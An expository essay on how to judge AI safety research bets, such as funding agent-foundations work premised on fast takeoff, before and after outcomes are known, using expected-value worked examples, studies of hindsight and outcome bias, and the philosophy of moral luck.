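# Judging AI safety research bets before and after the outcome is known

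## What a research bet is, and the two ways of judging one

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The systems that worry them most don't exist yet, so anyone who funds this work or devotes a career to it has to guess what those systems will be like and how they will arrive. A *research bet* is a commitment of money or years to work whose value depends heavily on which future comes about. The future in which the bet could succeed is its *decisive scenario*.

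People can judge such a bet by its *ex ante* value or its *ex post* value. The *ex ante* value is the expected value of the choice, given what was known or believed at the time. The *ex post* value is the value the choice turned out to have. The two judgments will usually disagree for a bet on an unlikely scenario, because unlikely scenarios usually don't occur.

A medical example shows how the two judgments can differ. In Reducing Suffering's *instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism*, Brian Tomasik imagines a doctor choosing between two procedures. The first always causes ten minutes of pain. The second causes no pain nine times in ten and twenty minutes of it the tenth time, or two minutes in expectation. The doctor chooses the second, and the patient has twenty minutes of pain. Judged ex post, the choice caused ten more minutes of pain than the first procedure would have.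 Tomasik still calls it right, because a doctor who faces the same choice tomorrow ought to make it again. This holds only if the doctor's probabilities were roughly accurate, and a bad result can be a reason to revise them. A doctor can check those probabilities against other patients, but there are no past transitions to superhuman AI against which to check a research bet.

People who care about results don't have to judge choices by results alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total return is what makes a stock investment good, but the best way to choose may still be to buy an index fund. Similarly, a funder can believe that only the actual reduction in risk matters in the end and still choose by expected value, because the funder can't know the actual reduction in advance.

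### Takeoff, agent foundations and prosaic alignment

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Other definitions, some of them listed by AI Impacts, use different cutoffs or are based on the growth of world output instead. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually cite *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

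*Agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised agents. It is meant to make it possible to align very capable AI, so that it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein set out the agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). MIRI chose the name to distinguish this agenda from a second one, according to a later note on its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Topics include how an ideal decision procedure would choose and how to reason about logical facts that one lacks the means to deduce. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) sums up the agenda as "formal theories of agency and decision-making".

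*Prosaic alignment* is alignment research that works on AI built with current machine-learning methods and improves it step by step. Paul Christiano, one of its best-known advocates, said in an August 2019 interview (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*) that people at MIRI probably thought aligning such systems was impossible.

Each research programme is a bet. Agent foundations is most useful if safe AI needs theory that ordinary AI research would not produce in time. Prosaic alignment is most useful if very capable AI is developed from methods like today's and people can align it. These scenarios overlap less than one might hope, so the argument between the two camps has mattered to funders.

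### The expected value of a bet

Take a fixed amount of work, say one grant. Let *p* be the probability of the decisive scenario, *q* the chance that the work succeeds if that scenario comes about, and *d* the improvement in the outcome if the work succeeds. The value that the grant can expect from the decisive scenario is then

*p* × *q* × *d*

The last two factors together make up the *leverage* of the work, which is how much a unit of work changes the outcome in a given scenario, averaged over success and failure. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) equivalently defines leverage as expected impact conditional on a scenario.

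Few projects are worth exactly nothing outside their decisive scenario, so the full sum runs over all the scenarios. With only fast and slow takeoff to consider, and with *F* and *S* for the leverage of the work in each, it is

*V* = *p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

Christiano made an estimate of this type in the AI Impacts interview. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, that really good work might cut that to 5%, and that one additional person might contribute a thousandth of the reduction. Five percentage points divided by a thousand is one part in 20,000, which Christiano thought "a good deal" for one career. Christiano also called the numbers "very made up" and expected to give different ones if asked again. Because the inputs are so uncertain, it is useful to check how far one can move before the decision changes, which is easier to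 see in a simpler example.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects and gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.2. Project A cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if takeoff is fast and does nothing if it is slow. Project B does a little good either way.

| | Risk cut if fast (probability 0.2) | Risk cut if slow (probability 0.8) | Expected risk cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1 point | 0 | 0.20 points |
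| Project B | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.18 points |

A is the better choice, but it will probably look worthless in hindsight. There is a four-in-five chance that takeoff is slow, in which case A achieves nothing and B would have achieved something. A's chance of visible success may also be much lower than one in five. If A's 1 point is really a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough that would cut the risk by 10 points, then A has only a one-in-fifty chance of achieving anything, even though its expected value is still 0.20.

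The two projects are equally good when *p* = 0.1*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/11, or about 18%. A is better than B when *p* is higher than that and worse when it is lower. The ex ante judgment of A therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to put *p* above 18%, not on whether takeoff later proves fast or slow.

The funder's 20% estimate is less than two points above the threshold for choosing A. It would be hard to justify 20% over 17% for an event of this kind, but a mistake near the threshold does little harm. Choosing A gives up about 0.013 points of risk reduction if the probability is 17%, but 0.145 points if it is 5%, which would make the choice a serious error.

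The threshold also depends on the other inputs. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at one scenario can build a research community that turns to other problems if the scenario does not occur. Suppose A has such a by-product, worth 0.05 points if takeoff is slow. The threshold then drops from 18% to about 14%. To show that A was a bad bet, a critic therefore has to address by-products as well as the speed of takeoff.

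### Why anyone works on an improbable scenario

A beats B by 0.9 points if takeoff is fast and loses by 0.2 if it is slow. The possible gain is 4.5 times the possible loss, and the odds against fast takeoff are 4 to 1, so A's expected score is slightly higher. Anyone who bets on an improbable scenario needs a similar argument, with a reason why the work would accomplish so much more in that scenario.

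Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise aiming direct safety research at fast takeoff, as a hedge, even for people who think slow takeoff more desirable. They argue that in a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period in which they could see what kind of AI they were dealing with, and their work then could be several times more valuable than work done without that knowledge. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and might bring hundreds of times as much safety work as had gone before. A paper written years earlier would add little to that total. A fast takeoff would allow neither this period nor the extra work, so the early paper would make up a larger share of all safety work.

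Soares and Fallenstein similarly chose problems that few others were studying, that normal AI research might not solve along the way, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. Each of these is a reason to think the work would otherwise go undone. They also wanted problems on which people could make progress right away, which bears on *q*.

But scarcity of other work raises leverage only if the scenario leaves some chance of success. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether a bit more work on a fast takeoff might change nothing if alignment there is close to hopeless. The reply beneath the essay conceded only a modest adjustment, on the ground that no existing argument about the difficulty of the problem was robust, so one should spread one's bets over a wide range of difficulties. That seems reasonable, although it requires humility about *q* from people who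 may have quite firm views on it. In a slow takeoff, early work keeps some value despite later crowding, but more of that value lies in work that later researchers would neglect or start too late.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn that a researcher choosing a technical problem can treat the probability of fast takeoff as given, but someone setting overall strategy cannot, because strategy may change that probability. To illustrate with invented figures, if the risk of catastrophe is 30% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow lowers the total risk by 0.2 points, as much as all of project A. Their own example is AI modelled on the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand and control, which is bad if takeoff is fast. But its opacity might also keep it from improving itself quickly, making a fast takeoff less likely, and someone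 who assumed fast takeoff from the start would miss that benefit.

The value of safety work also depends on how good the future it protects would be. Forethought compared scenarios by their *timelines*, meaning here the date by which AI can do all AI research and development without people. Its two estimators multiplied the reduction in takeover risk (the risk that AI seizes control) by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Both thought that future would be better if full automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%. A person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do the same amount of good. Forethought found it plausible that well-informed researchers who could start immediately would manage this, but doubted that funders would.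 The estimates are uncertain, and Forethought conceded that it might easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

Timelines and takeoff speed are different, but Forethought expects takeoff to be faster when timelines are short, so a similar discount might apply to futures that survive a fast takeoff, relative to those that survive a slow one. If it does, the threshold for project A rises from 18% to about 22% on the milder estimate and about 25% on the harsher one. The funder's 20% is then too low, so a fairly small disagreement about something neither project affects makes B the better choice.

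### Whose probability counts

So far the example has used the funder's own probability, which is one of several standards that philosophers who judge acts by their expected consequences have had to choose between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the options with rotten meat. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten, and they fall ill. He did not foresee the harm, but he would have if he had paid attention. His son Don gives the same meat to his little sister. Don knows too little about food to foresee the harm even with care, though better-informed people could. Whether Bob and Don acted wrongly depends on whether we judge them by what they foresaw, what they could have foreseen, or what someone with more knowledge would have expected.

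For research bets the corresponding tests are these:

- The own-belief standard: was the bet a good one, given the probabilities that the bettor sincerely held?
- The evidence standard: was it a good one, given the probabilities that the evidence available at the time supported?
- The critics' standard: was it a good one, given the probabilities that the best-informed opponents held at the time?

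The same choice can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose the funder sincerely believes in 20% and picks A, for an expected 0.20 points against B's 0.18. That choice passes the own-belief standard. But suppose a careful reading of the available evidence would have supported only 10%, and the best-informed critics said 5%. A is worth 0.10 and B 0.19 at 10%, and the gap widens to 0.05 against 0.195 at 5%, so the choice fails the other two standards. All three verdicts already held on the day of the grant and don't depend on what happened to takeoff afterwards.

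Some critics of a scenario still give it a probability above the threshold. Christiano became the leading defender of the view that takeoff will be gradual, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. At that probability, A is worth 0.33 points and B 0.17. Someone can therefore argue that a scenario is unlikely and still have to agree that the bet on it was sound, at least if both sides mean the same thing by "fast".

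The standards apply to *q* and *d* as much as to *p*. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve AI safety on paper in advance, and he was much more hopeful than MIRI about systems like current ones. Two people can agree on how AI will arrive and still disagree about a research bet because one thinks the work cannot succeed.

Which standard to use depends on the purpose. The bettor's own belief is the right test of good faith, but it is far too easy to pass as a test of judgment, since any bet looks good to someone who rates its chances highly enough. The critics' standard is more demanding, and critics often leave their numbers in writing. But critics can be wrong, and people who already know the result will be tempted to count whoever turned out right as "best-informed". The evidence standard is closest to what people usually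 mean when they ask whether a bet was reasonable, but evidence about unprecedented events rarely supports a single number. If it supported any estimate between 10% and 30%, then A and B were both defensible before the outcome was known.

### Decisions and results

A good or bad decision can have a good or bad result, which makes four combinations. Mark Otto, a retired US government statistician, names all four in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). Research bets need a fifth entry, for results that are not yet known. The table applies the evidence standard to a funder who chose project A.

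| Decision | Result | Otto's name for it | What it means for project A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Deserved win | The evidence supported 20%; takeoff was fast and the work succeeded |
| Good | Bad | Bad beat | The evidence supported 20%; takeoff was slow |
| Bad | Good | Dumb luck | The evidence supported 10%; takeoff was fast anyway and the work succeeded |
| Bad | Bad | Just deserts | The evidence supported 10%; takeoff was slow |
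| Good or bad | Pending | (none) | Nobody yet knows whether takeoff will be fast or slow |

The table leaves out another way to get a bad result. Takeoff may be fast, as the funder feared, and the work may still fail. If A was the one-in-ten shot at a breakthrough described above, the work fails in nine out of ten fast takeoffs.

Otto considers dumb luck the most harmful of the four, because people reward it before anyone notices that the reasoning was poor. It can also be hard to tell from a deserved win. Otto recalls a dry year when American duck numbers were low, but the model that guided hunting rules still prescribed a liberal season. The technical team adopted the prescription, partly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. It later learned that none of the regulatory teams had taken the full season. Otto leaves open whether the team made a good decision or was lucky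 with a bad one, even though the people involved, the model and the result are all on record.

A bet on fast takeoff stays in the bottom row until AI has either gone from human level to far beyond it or taken too long for the change to count as fast, but the bet's ex ante value can be judged the whole time. New evidence that arrives in the meantime bears on new decisions differently from old ones. Suppose that five years after the grant to project A, the evidence supports only a 10% chance of fast takeoff, down from 20%. The next grant should go to B, but the old grant was still a good decision unless the new evidence also shows that the 20% rested on a mistake someone could have caught at the time.

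## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and whether results may count

Anyone who reviews the grant to project A years later will know how takeoff went, and that knowledge can distort the review in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, imagine a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of becoming president. After the election, the same voter believes that the chance in August was at least 80%. *Outcome bias* is rating a decision better or worse because of its result, even though the information available at the time was the same either way. For example, someone who knows that a heart operation kills 8% of patients shows outcome bias if they call the choice to operate sound when the patient lives and unsound when the patient dies.

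The voter has changed the probability, while the judge of the operation still accepts the 8% and has changed only the verdict. If takeoff is slow, a reviewer with hindsight bias will say that nobody could reasonably have given fast takeoff a 20% chance. A reviewer with outcome bias will accept the 20% but still mark the funder down because A achieved nothing. The same reviewer can easily have both biases.

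### How a known result changes remembered probabilities

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias and published them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). About 370 students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of a historical event or a psychotherapy case. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. A "before" group was not told which had occurred. Each of four "after" groups was told that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them had false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

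In all 24 comparisons, students who had heard of an outcome gave it a higher average probability than the "before" group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one set of English-speaking students, the probability given to a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark about British officers learning caution after defeats, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it slightly less.

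These differences alone don't prove an error, because one can learn something about a war from hearing who won it. Fischhoff's other two experiments deal with this problem by setting tasks that had a right answer. In one, 80 students who knew the supposed outcome had to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points above those of students who really didn't know. In the other, 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who had not heard the outcome, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high.

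Fischhoff also found that hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, with factors ranging from 1.2 to 3.5. Even the smallest factor would matter for project A. If fast takeoff has a 20% chance, the odds of a slow one are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.2 gives 4.8 to 1, which lowers the chance of fast takeoff to about 17%, just below the 18% at which A and B are equally good. If reviewers of AI forecasts make even this small an error, they may conclude that a good bet was a bad one.

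People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

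Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), who repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average gap between the groups of 0.6 standard deviations (*d* = 0.60). According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also confirmed a 1977 finding of hindsight bias about the results of scientific experiments (608 people, *d* = 0.40). But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found a small effect of 0.12. The atlas lists another failure, by Pinto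 (2024), but it describes the result in almost the same words as Seda's, so it may be the same study.

One or two failures shouldn't outweigh a literature of more than 800 papers by 2012, but they suggest that the size of the effect varies a lot. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a master's thesis that surveys the research, cites a 1991 meta-analysis that found a small effect and a 2004 one that found a small to medium effect. Gordon adds that a small shift can still reverse many decisions that depend on a probability threshold, as the choice between A and B does. The bias also tends to be stronger when the outcome is bad or surprising, so a review after an AI catastrophe would be especially prone to it.

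### How a known result changes the rating of a decision

Fischhoff's students judged probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether the outcome also affects how people rate a decision when the probabilities are fixed. In most of their five experiments, they told participants the chances the decision maker had faced, and then the outcome. The heart operation described above, from the first experiment, would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but carried an 8% risk of death.

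| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, on a scale from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between gambles or sums of money, −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions (−30 to 30) and future competence (0 to 100) | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher |
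| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose gambles for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

The third experiment is probably the cleanest, because participants were to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the outcome and that the decision maker knew no more than they did. A medical case might seem to leave something out. In one roulette case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They even took account of forgone winnings, rating the choice of the safer option 5.0 points higher on average when the rejected gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

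The fifth experiment paired better decisions with worse results. In one version, another student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is mostly black, than after a red one. The student who lost had therefore made a better decision than the one who won, but participants still tended to become more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser.

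Baron and Hershey could only partly explain the bias. A death on the operating table may draw attention to the arguments against operating, but the researchers found signs of this in only some types of case. A few participants in the fourth experiment seemed to think of luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

Baron and Hershey found that people judged decisions by their results even when they believed results should not count. They asked the last eight participants in the first experiment whether results should count, and seven said no. Those seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. The fourth experiment counted only the ratings of people who thought results were irrelevant, and the bias appeared there too.

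The first experiment had only 20 participants, so its estimate was rough. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. On the scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect size was 1.10 when a physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. These are large effects, although they come from a single scenario. Because no group rated the decision without knowing the result, the study can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

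Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought results should count. Only 44 said they should not, and even they rated successes higher (*d* = 0.64). Everyone answered that question after learning the result, which may have influenced their answers. Still, fewer people seem to accept that a good decision can end badly than decision analysts might hope. A funder who wants reviewers to apply this idea will have to explain it, and will probably have to do more than that.

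### What reduces the biases

Most remedies for hindsight bias have failed. Gordon's survey reports no reduction from paying people for accuracy, urging them to try harder, warning them about the bias, giving them feedback on earlier errors, or group discussion. Training people to judge their own performance doesn't seem to help either. In an experiment with about 400 participants, reported in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their later performance than it had been (*d* = 0.36), and the training made no significant difference to this bias.

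The most successful remedy is to *consider the opposite*, which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who gave a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Gordon reports that people have to list the alternatives, because just asking them to think about them does nothing. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three, because people who struggle to produce a long list tend to take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

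The method works less clearly for professional evaluators. Roese and Vohs cite a 1997 study by Anderson and colleagues as support for the method, but Gordon reports that it failed in that study with professional judges who were evaluating auditors. Expertise in the subject does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 one, which drew on more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

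*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* mentions the possibility that considering the opposite works simply because people split the difference between competing explanations and end up near the middle. That would be a problem for bets on improbable scenarios. Suppose the evidence supported a 5% chance of fast takeoff, takeoff was fast, and reviewers now remember the chance as 10%. A remedy that moves every estimate towards 50% would move theirs further from 5%.

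If a forecast is written down before the result is known, nobody has to rely on memory, which can mislead even people who don't think they saw the outcome coming. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but their memory of what they had expected still moved towards what happened. A written record does not stop knowledge of the outcome from changing how people interpret the evidence or judge the decision. Fischhoff's students read a description differently once they knew the ending, even with the whole text in front of them. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the exact probabilities and still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

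It would therefore be better to give the record to reviewers who don't know the result. Gordon describes an Israeli intelligence training exercise, as told by colleagues who had served there. Cadets receive reports much like those available before the surprise attack of October 1973, with details disguised, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict the war, although Israelis commonly regard missing it in 1973 as a gross intelligence failure. This evidence is anecdotal. Nobody could hide a result as conspicuous as a fast takeoff from project A's reviewers, but they could assess the reasoning while the question is still open.

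Some evidence suggests that people can partly set a known result aside. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants judge the same scenarios several times. Their probability estimates fell again when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight. Some of the bias may therefore come from how people understand the task, so funders have reason to word the question carefully, even though clearer instructions did little to reduce the bias in earlier studies.

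### Why a result should not count

To call the effect of a result a *bias*, one has to show that the result is irrelevant. Baron and Hershey's argument has four steps:

1. Decision makers can use only the information they have, or can get, at the time.
2. The quality of a decision depends on how well it fits that information, meaning the probabilities of the possible outcomes and how good or bad each would be.
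3. To a judge who already has all of that information, the result adds nothing about how the choice looked at the time.
4. Such a judge should therefore give the decision the same rating whatever the result.

The first step is hard to deny. Baron and Hershey remark that an outcome by itself could improve a decision only if the decision maker were clairvoyant. The second step is a claim about what "quality" means, and one can reject it. The third step holds only if the judge is fully informed, which real judges seldom are.

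To make that condition precise, Baron and Hershey divide information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. *Actor information* is known only to the decision maker at the time of the decision, *judge information* only to the judge at the time of the evaluation, and *joint information* to both. For project A, published forecasts of takeoff and the written case for the grant would be joint information. A private conversation that convinced the funder of the researchers' ability would be actor information. The actual speed of takeoff is judge information. They designed their experiments to leave no actor information, so that any effect of the result on the judge's evaluation had to be a mistake.

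Roese and Vohs write that the law of many countries applies a similar principle, under which a court may judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. They give the example of a physician who misses a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray plainly shows the tumour, and a second physician testifies that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment now, but the first physician didn't have it. This legal test matches the evidence standard for research bets, because it covers what people could have known as well as what they believed. Roese and Vohs cite many studies in which people fail to apply the test when they judge a defendant's conduct.

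### When the judge knows less than the decision maker did

Outside the laboratory, the person who made a decision nearly always knew something that the person judging it does not (actor information), so the result can be evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that if all we know about a space launch is that it ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. They also discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down. Some read that the patient fell and others that nothing happened. Learning of a fall changed the nurses' judgment of how likely it had been. That could be hindsight bias, but it could also be a sensible inference that the patient had been restless and that the colleague could have noticed.

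The objection narrows the argument without refuting it. It applies to the third step, and the result becomes weaker evidence as the missing information comes to light. If the ward's notes show that the patient was calm and alert, the fall is no longer much evidence about the colleague's judgment. Results are most useful when decision makers have left few records or have a motive to misrepresent what they knew. Funders and researchers may well have that motive, since their reputations depend on past bets.

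How much we can learn from a result also depends on which part of the bet it concerns. A funder is unlikely to have had private knowledge of how fast takeoff would be, so a slow takeoff is weak evidence of how carefully the funder chose the 20%. But the funder may well have known things about the research team that outsiders didn't. If the team produces nothing in five years, that is better evidence of a careless choice, because the funder could have investigated *q*, the chance that the work succeeds, at the time.

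Results can also teach people about probabilities in similar cases. Someone who draws several black cards from an unknown deck should expect more of them. Baron and Hershey point out that this helps only in a series of similar decisions. A funder who makes fifty grants to young researchers can learn from how the grants turn out. There will probably be only one transition to superhuman AI, and what people learn about takeoff from it will come too late for most of the bets on it.

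### Gambles that only success could justify

A deeper objection is to the second step. In *Moral Luck* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to live in Tahiti because he believes he can become a great artist there. The painter cannot know in advance whether he has the gift, and Williams doubted that he could even have reasonable grounds for confidence. Williams held that only success could justify the painter's choice, if anything could. If he fails, he will have no basis for thinking he was justified, however carefully he deliberated.

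When someone gives up a safe career to work on agent foundations, nobody can tell them how likely the theory is to work. Years later, they may find it impossible to judge whether they chose well separately from whether the theory worked.

But Williams did not think that every failure counts against the choice. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops Gauguin from ever painting again, his project has failed through outside bad luck, which doesn't show that he was wrong to try. He was wrong only if he paints and turns out to lack the gift. For a bet on fast takeoff, a slow takeoff seems closer to the injury, since the work never got the conditions it was meant for. So even on Williams's view, the most likely way for such a bet to fail may leave it neither justified nor discredited. The failure would count against the bet if the decisive scenario occurred and the work proved useless in it.

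Thomas Nagel replied to Williams in an essay with the same title. He used *moral luck* for cases in which we judge people morally for things partly beyond their control. Two drivers may be equally careless, but if a child runs in front of one of them, we blame that driver far more. This conflicts with the belief that people are to blame only for what they control. Nagel found similar luck in people's characters, in the situations they face and in the causes of their choices. He argued that if we judged people strictly for what they control, there would be almost nothing left to judge. He did not claim to have resolved the conflict.

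Nagel found the Gauguin case less persuasive. He thought success might settle how Gauguin feels about his life without justifying him morally. If success did justify him morally, Gauguin could have said before leaving that he would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not. A funder could similarly say that backing A will be right if takeoff is fast and wrong if it is slow, but this doesn't help the funder decide whether to back A today. To use the statement to decide, the funder has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities, which leads back to ex ante value.

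One reply to the puzzle about the drivers, along the lines of the philosopher Norvin Richards's *Luck and Desert* (1986), is that the accident is evidence of how careless the driver was. We rarely know this exactly, and a crash suggests that the carelessness was serious. If we knew that both drivers had been equally careless, we would have to agree that they deserved the same blame. The crash is then a clue to actor information, like the disaster in Baron and Hershey's example. This reply may not remove the whole puzzle, since many people would still feel that the driver who killed a child had done something worse. But that feeling is about what the driver did to the child, and someone who shares it can still rate the two drivers' judgment as equally poor.

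### A rule for research bets

A judge should change their verdict on the original reasoning only if the result leads them to learn something about what the bettor knew at the time, could have found out, or did with that knowledge. Otherwise, the result should affect only later decisions.

One way to apply the rule is to write out a criticism without mentioning the result. "The funder counted the same evidence twice and arrived at 20% when the evidence supported only 10%" is a fair criticism whether takeoff was fast or slow. "The funder bet on a fast takeoff that never came" contains no criticism apart from the result. It is legitimate for a slow takeoff to prompt a reviewer to reread the grant and find the double counting, but the reviewer should search just as hard through bets that succeeded. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies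 that turned out well. If only failed bets get this scrutiny, their backers will seem to reason worse than other people even if they don't.

If the record is missing, the result can serve as weak evidence in its place until the record is found. It is hard to keep new knowledge from affecting the judgment of an old grant, because learning and hindsight bias can occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people who learned facts about a subject remembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they had been, and also made better estimates about new cases. Similarly, a reviewer may know more about AI than the funder did and still be a poor judge of what the funder could have known.

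The rule applies to praise as well. If takeoff is fast, that outcome may come to seem obvious and A's backers far-sighted. Fischhoff called it "quite flattering" to believe that we would have known all along. Suppose the evidence had supported only a 10% chance of fast takeoff, or odds of 1 to 9, which made A the wrong choice. If hindsight doubles those odds, reviewers will put the chance at 18%, where A is as good as B. Fischhoff found that less probable outcomes tended to get a larger boost. At the largest factor, 3.5, the chance would seem to have been 28%, and A would look clearly better than B.

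Its backers might then trust their next forecast too much. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people guessed which member of a couple had been unfaithful. Those told they had guessed right later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may often be surprised by the future. Meanwhile, the critic who gave fast takeoff a 5% chance would look foolish, even though the evidence supported a figure closer to 5% than to the funder's 20%.

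## Telling bad luck from bad judgment

If takeoff is slow, project A will have failed, and its reviewers may still not know whether the funder judged badly or was unlucky. They could learn more from a series of bets than from one, but they would need a very long series if each bet was unlikely to succeed.

If a good judge's long shots succeed 20% of the time and a poor judge's succeed 2% of the time, any one bet has an 80% chance of failing if the judge is good and a 98% chance if the judge is poor. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, so for a failure it is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. An observer who started out 50% sure that the judge was good should still be 45% sure after one failure. A success has a ratio of 0.20/0.02, or 10, and would make the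 same observer 91% sure.

| Observed results | Likelihood ratio, good judge to poor | Chance that the judge is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 0.82 | 45% |
| 5 failures | 0.36 | 27% |
| 10 failures | 0.13 | 12% |
| 15 failures | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 success | 10 | 91% |
| 1 success and 11 failures | 1.07 | 52% |

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against the good judge takes about 15 straight failures. An organisation that placed one such bet a year would need 15 years, and even a good judge has about a 3.5% chance of a run that bad. A good judge would have five failures in a row about one time in three. Funders who practise hits-based giving, hoping that a few large successes will make up for many failures, should expect such runs. The task is usually harder than in this example, where the two judges' success rates are so far apart. If the poor judge succeeded 10% of the time, reaching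 20 to 1 would take 26 straight failures.

The ratio of 10 for a success holds only if the observer picked the bet before knowing its outcome. More often, people notice a forecaster because of a spectacular success. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economic forecasters to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. The reason, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme predictions are rare among people who consider all the available information and more common among those who overreact to signals.

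In an invented example, 100 good judges each make one long-shot prediction, and about 20 come true. Another 100 poor judges each make 20 such predictions, and about 40 of the 2,000 come true. Poor judges then account for two-thirds of the successes, even though each prediction by a good judge was ten times as likely to succeed. Using a person's success as evidence of good judgment therefore requires counting their failures too.

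### Ten projects that need the same future

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied this way only if the bets are independent, and research bets often aren't. An organisation might fund ten projects that all need a fast takeoff. If takeoff is slow, all ten fail for the same reason. A reviewer who counted ten separate failures would get odds of nearly 8 to 1 against the organisation being a good judge. But the organisation has made only one long-shot bet, on how AI will arrive, so the ratio is still about 0.82.

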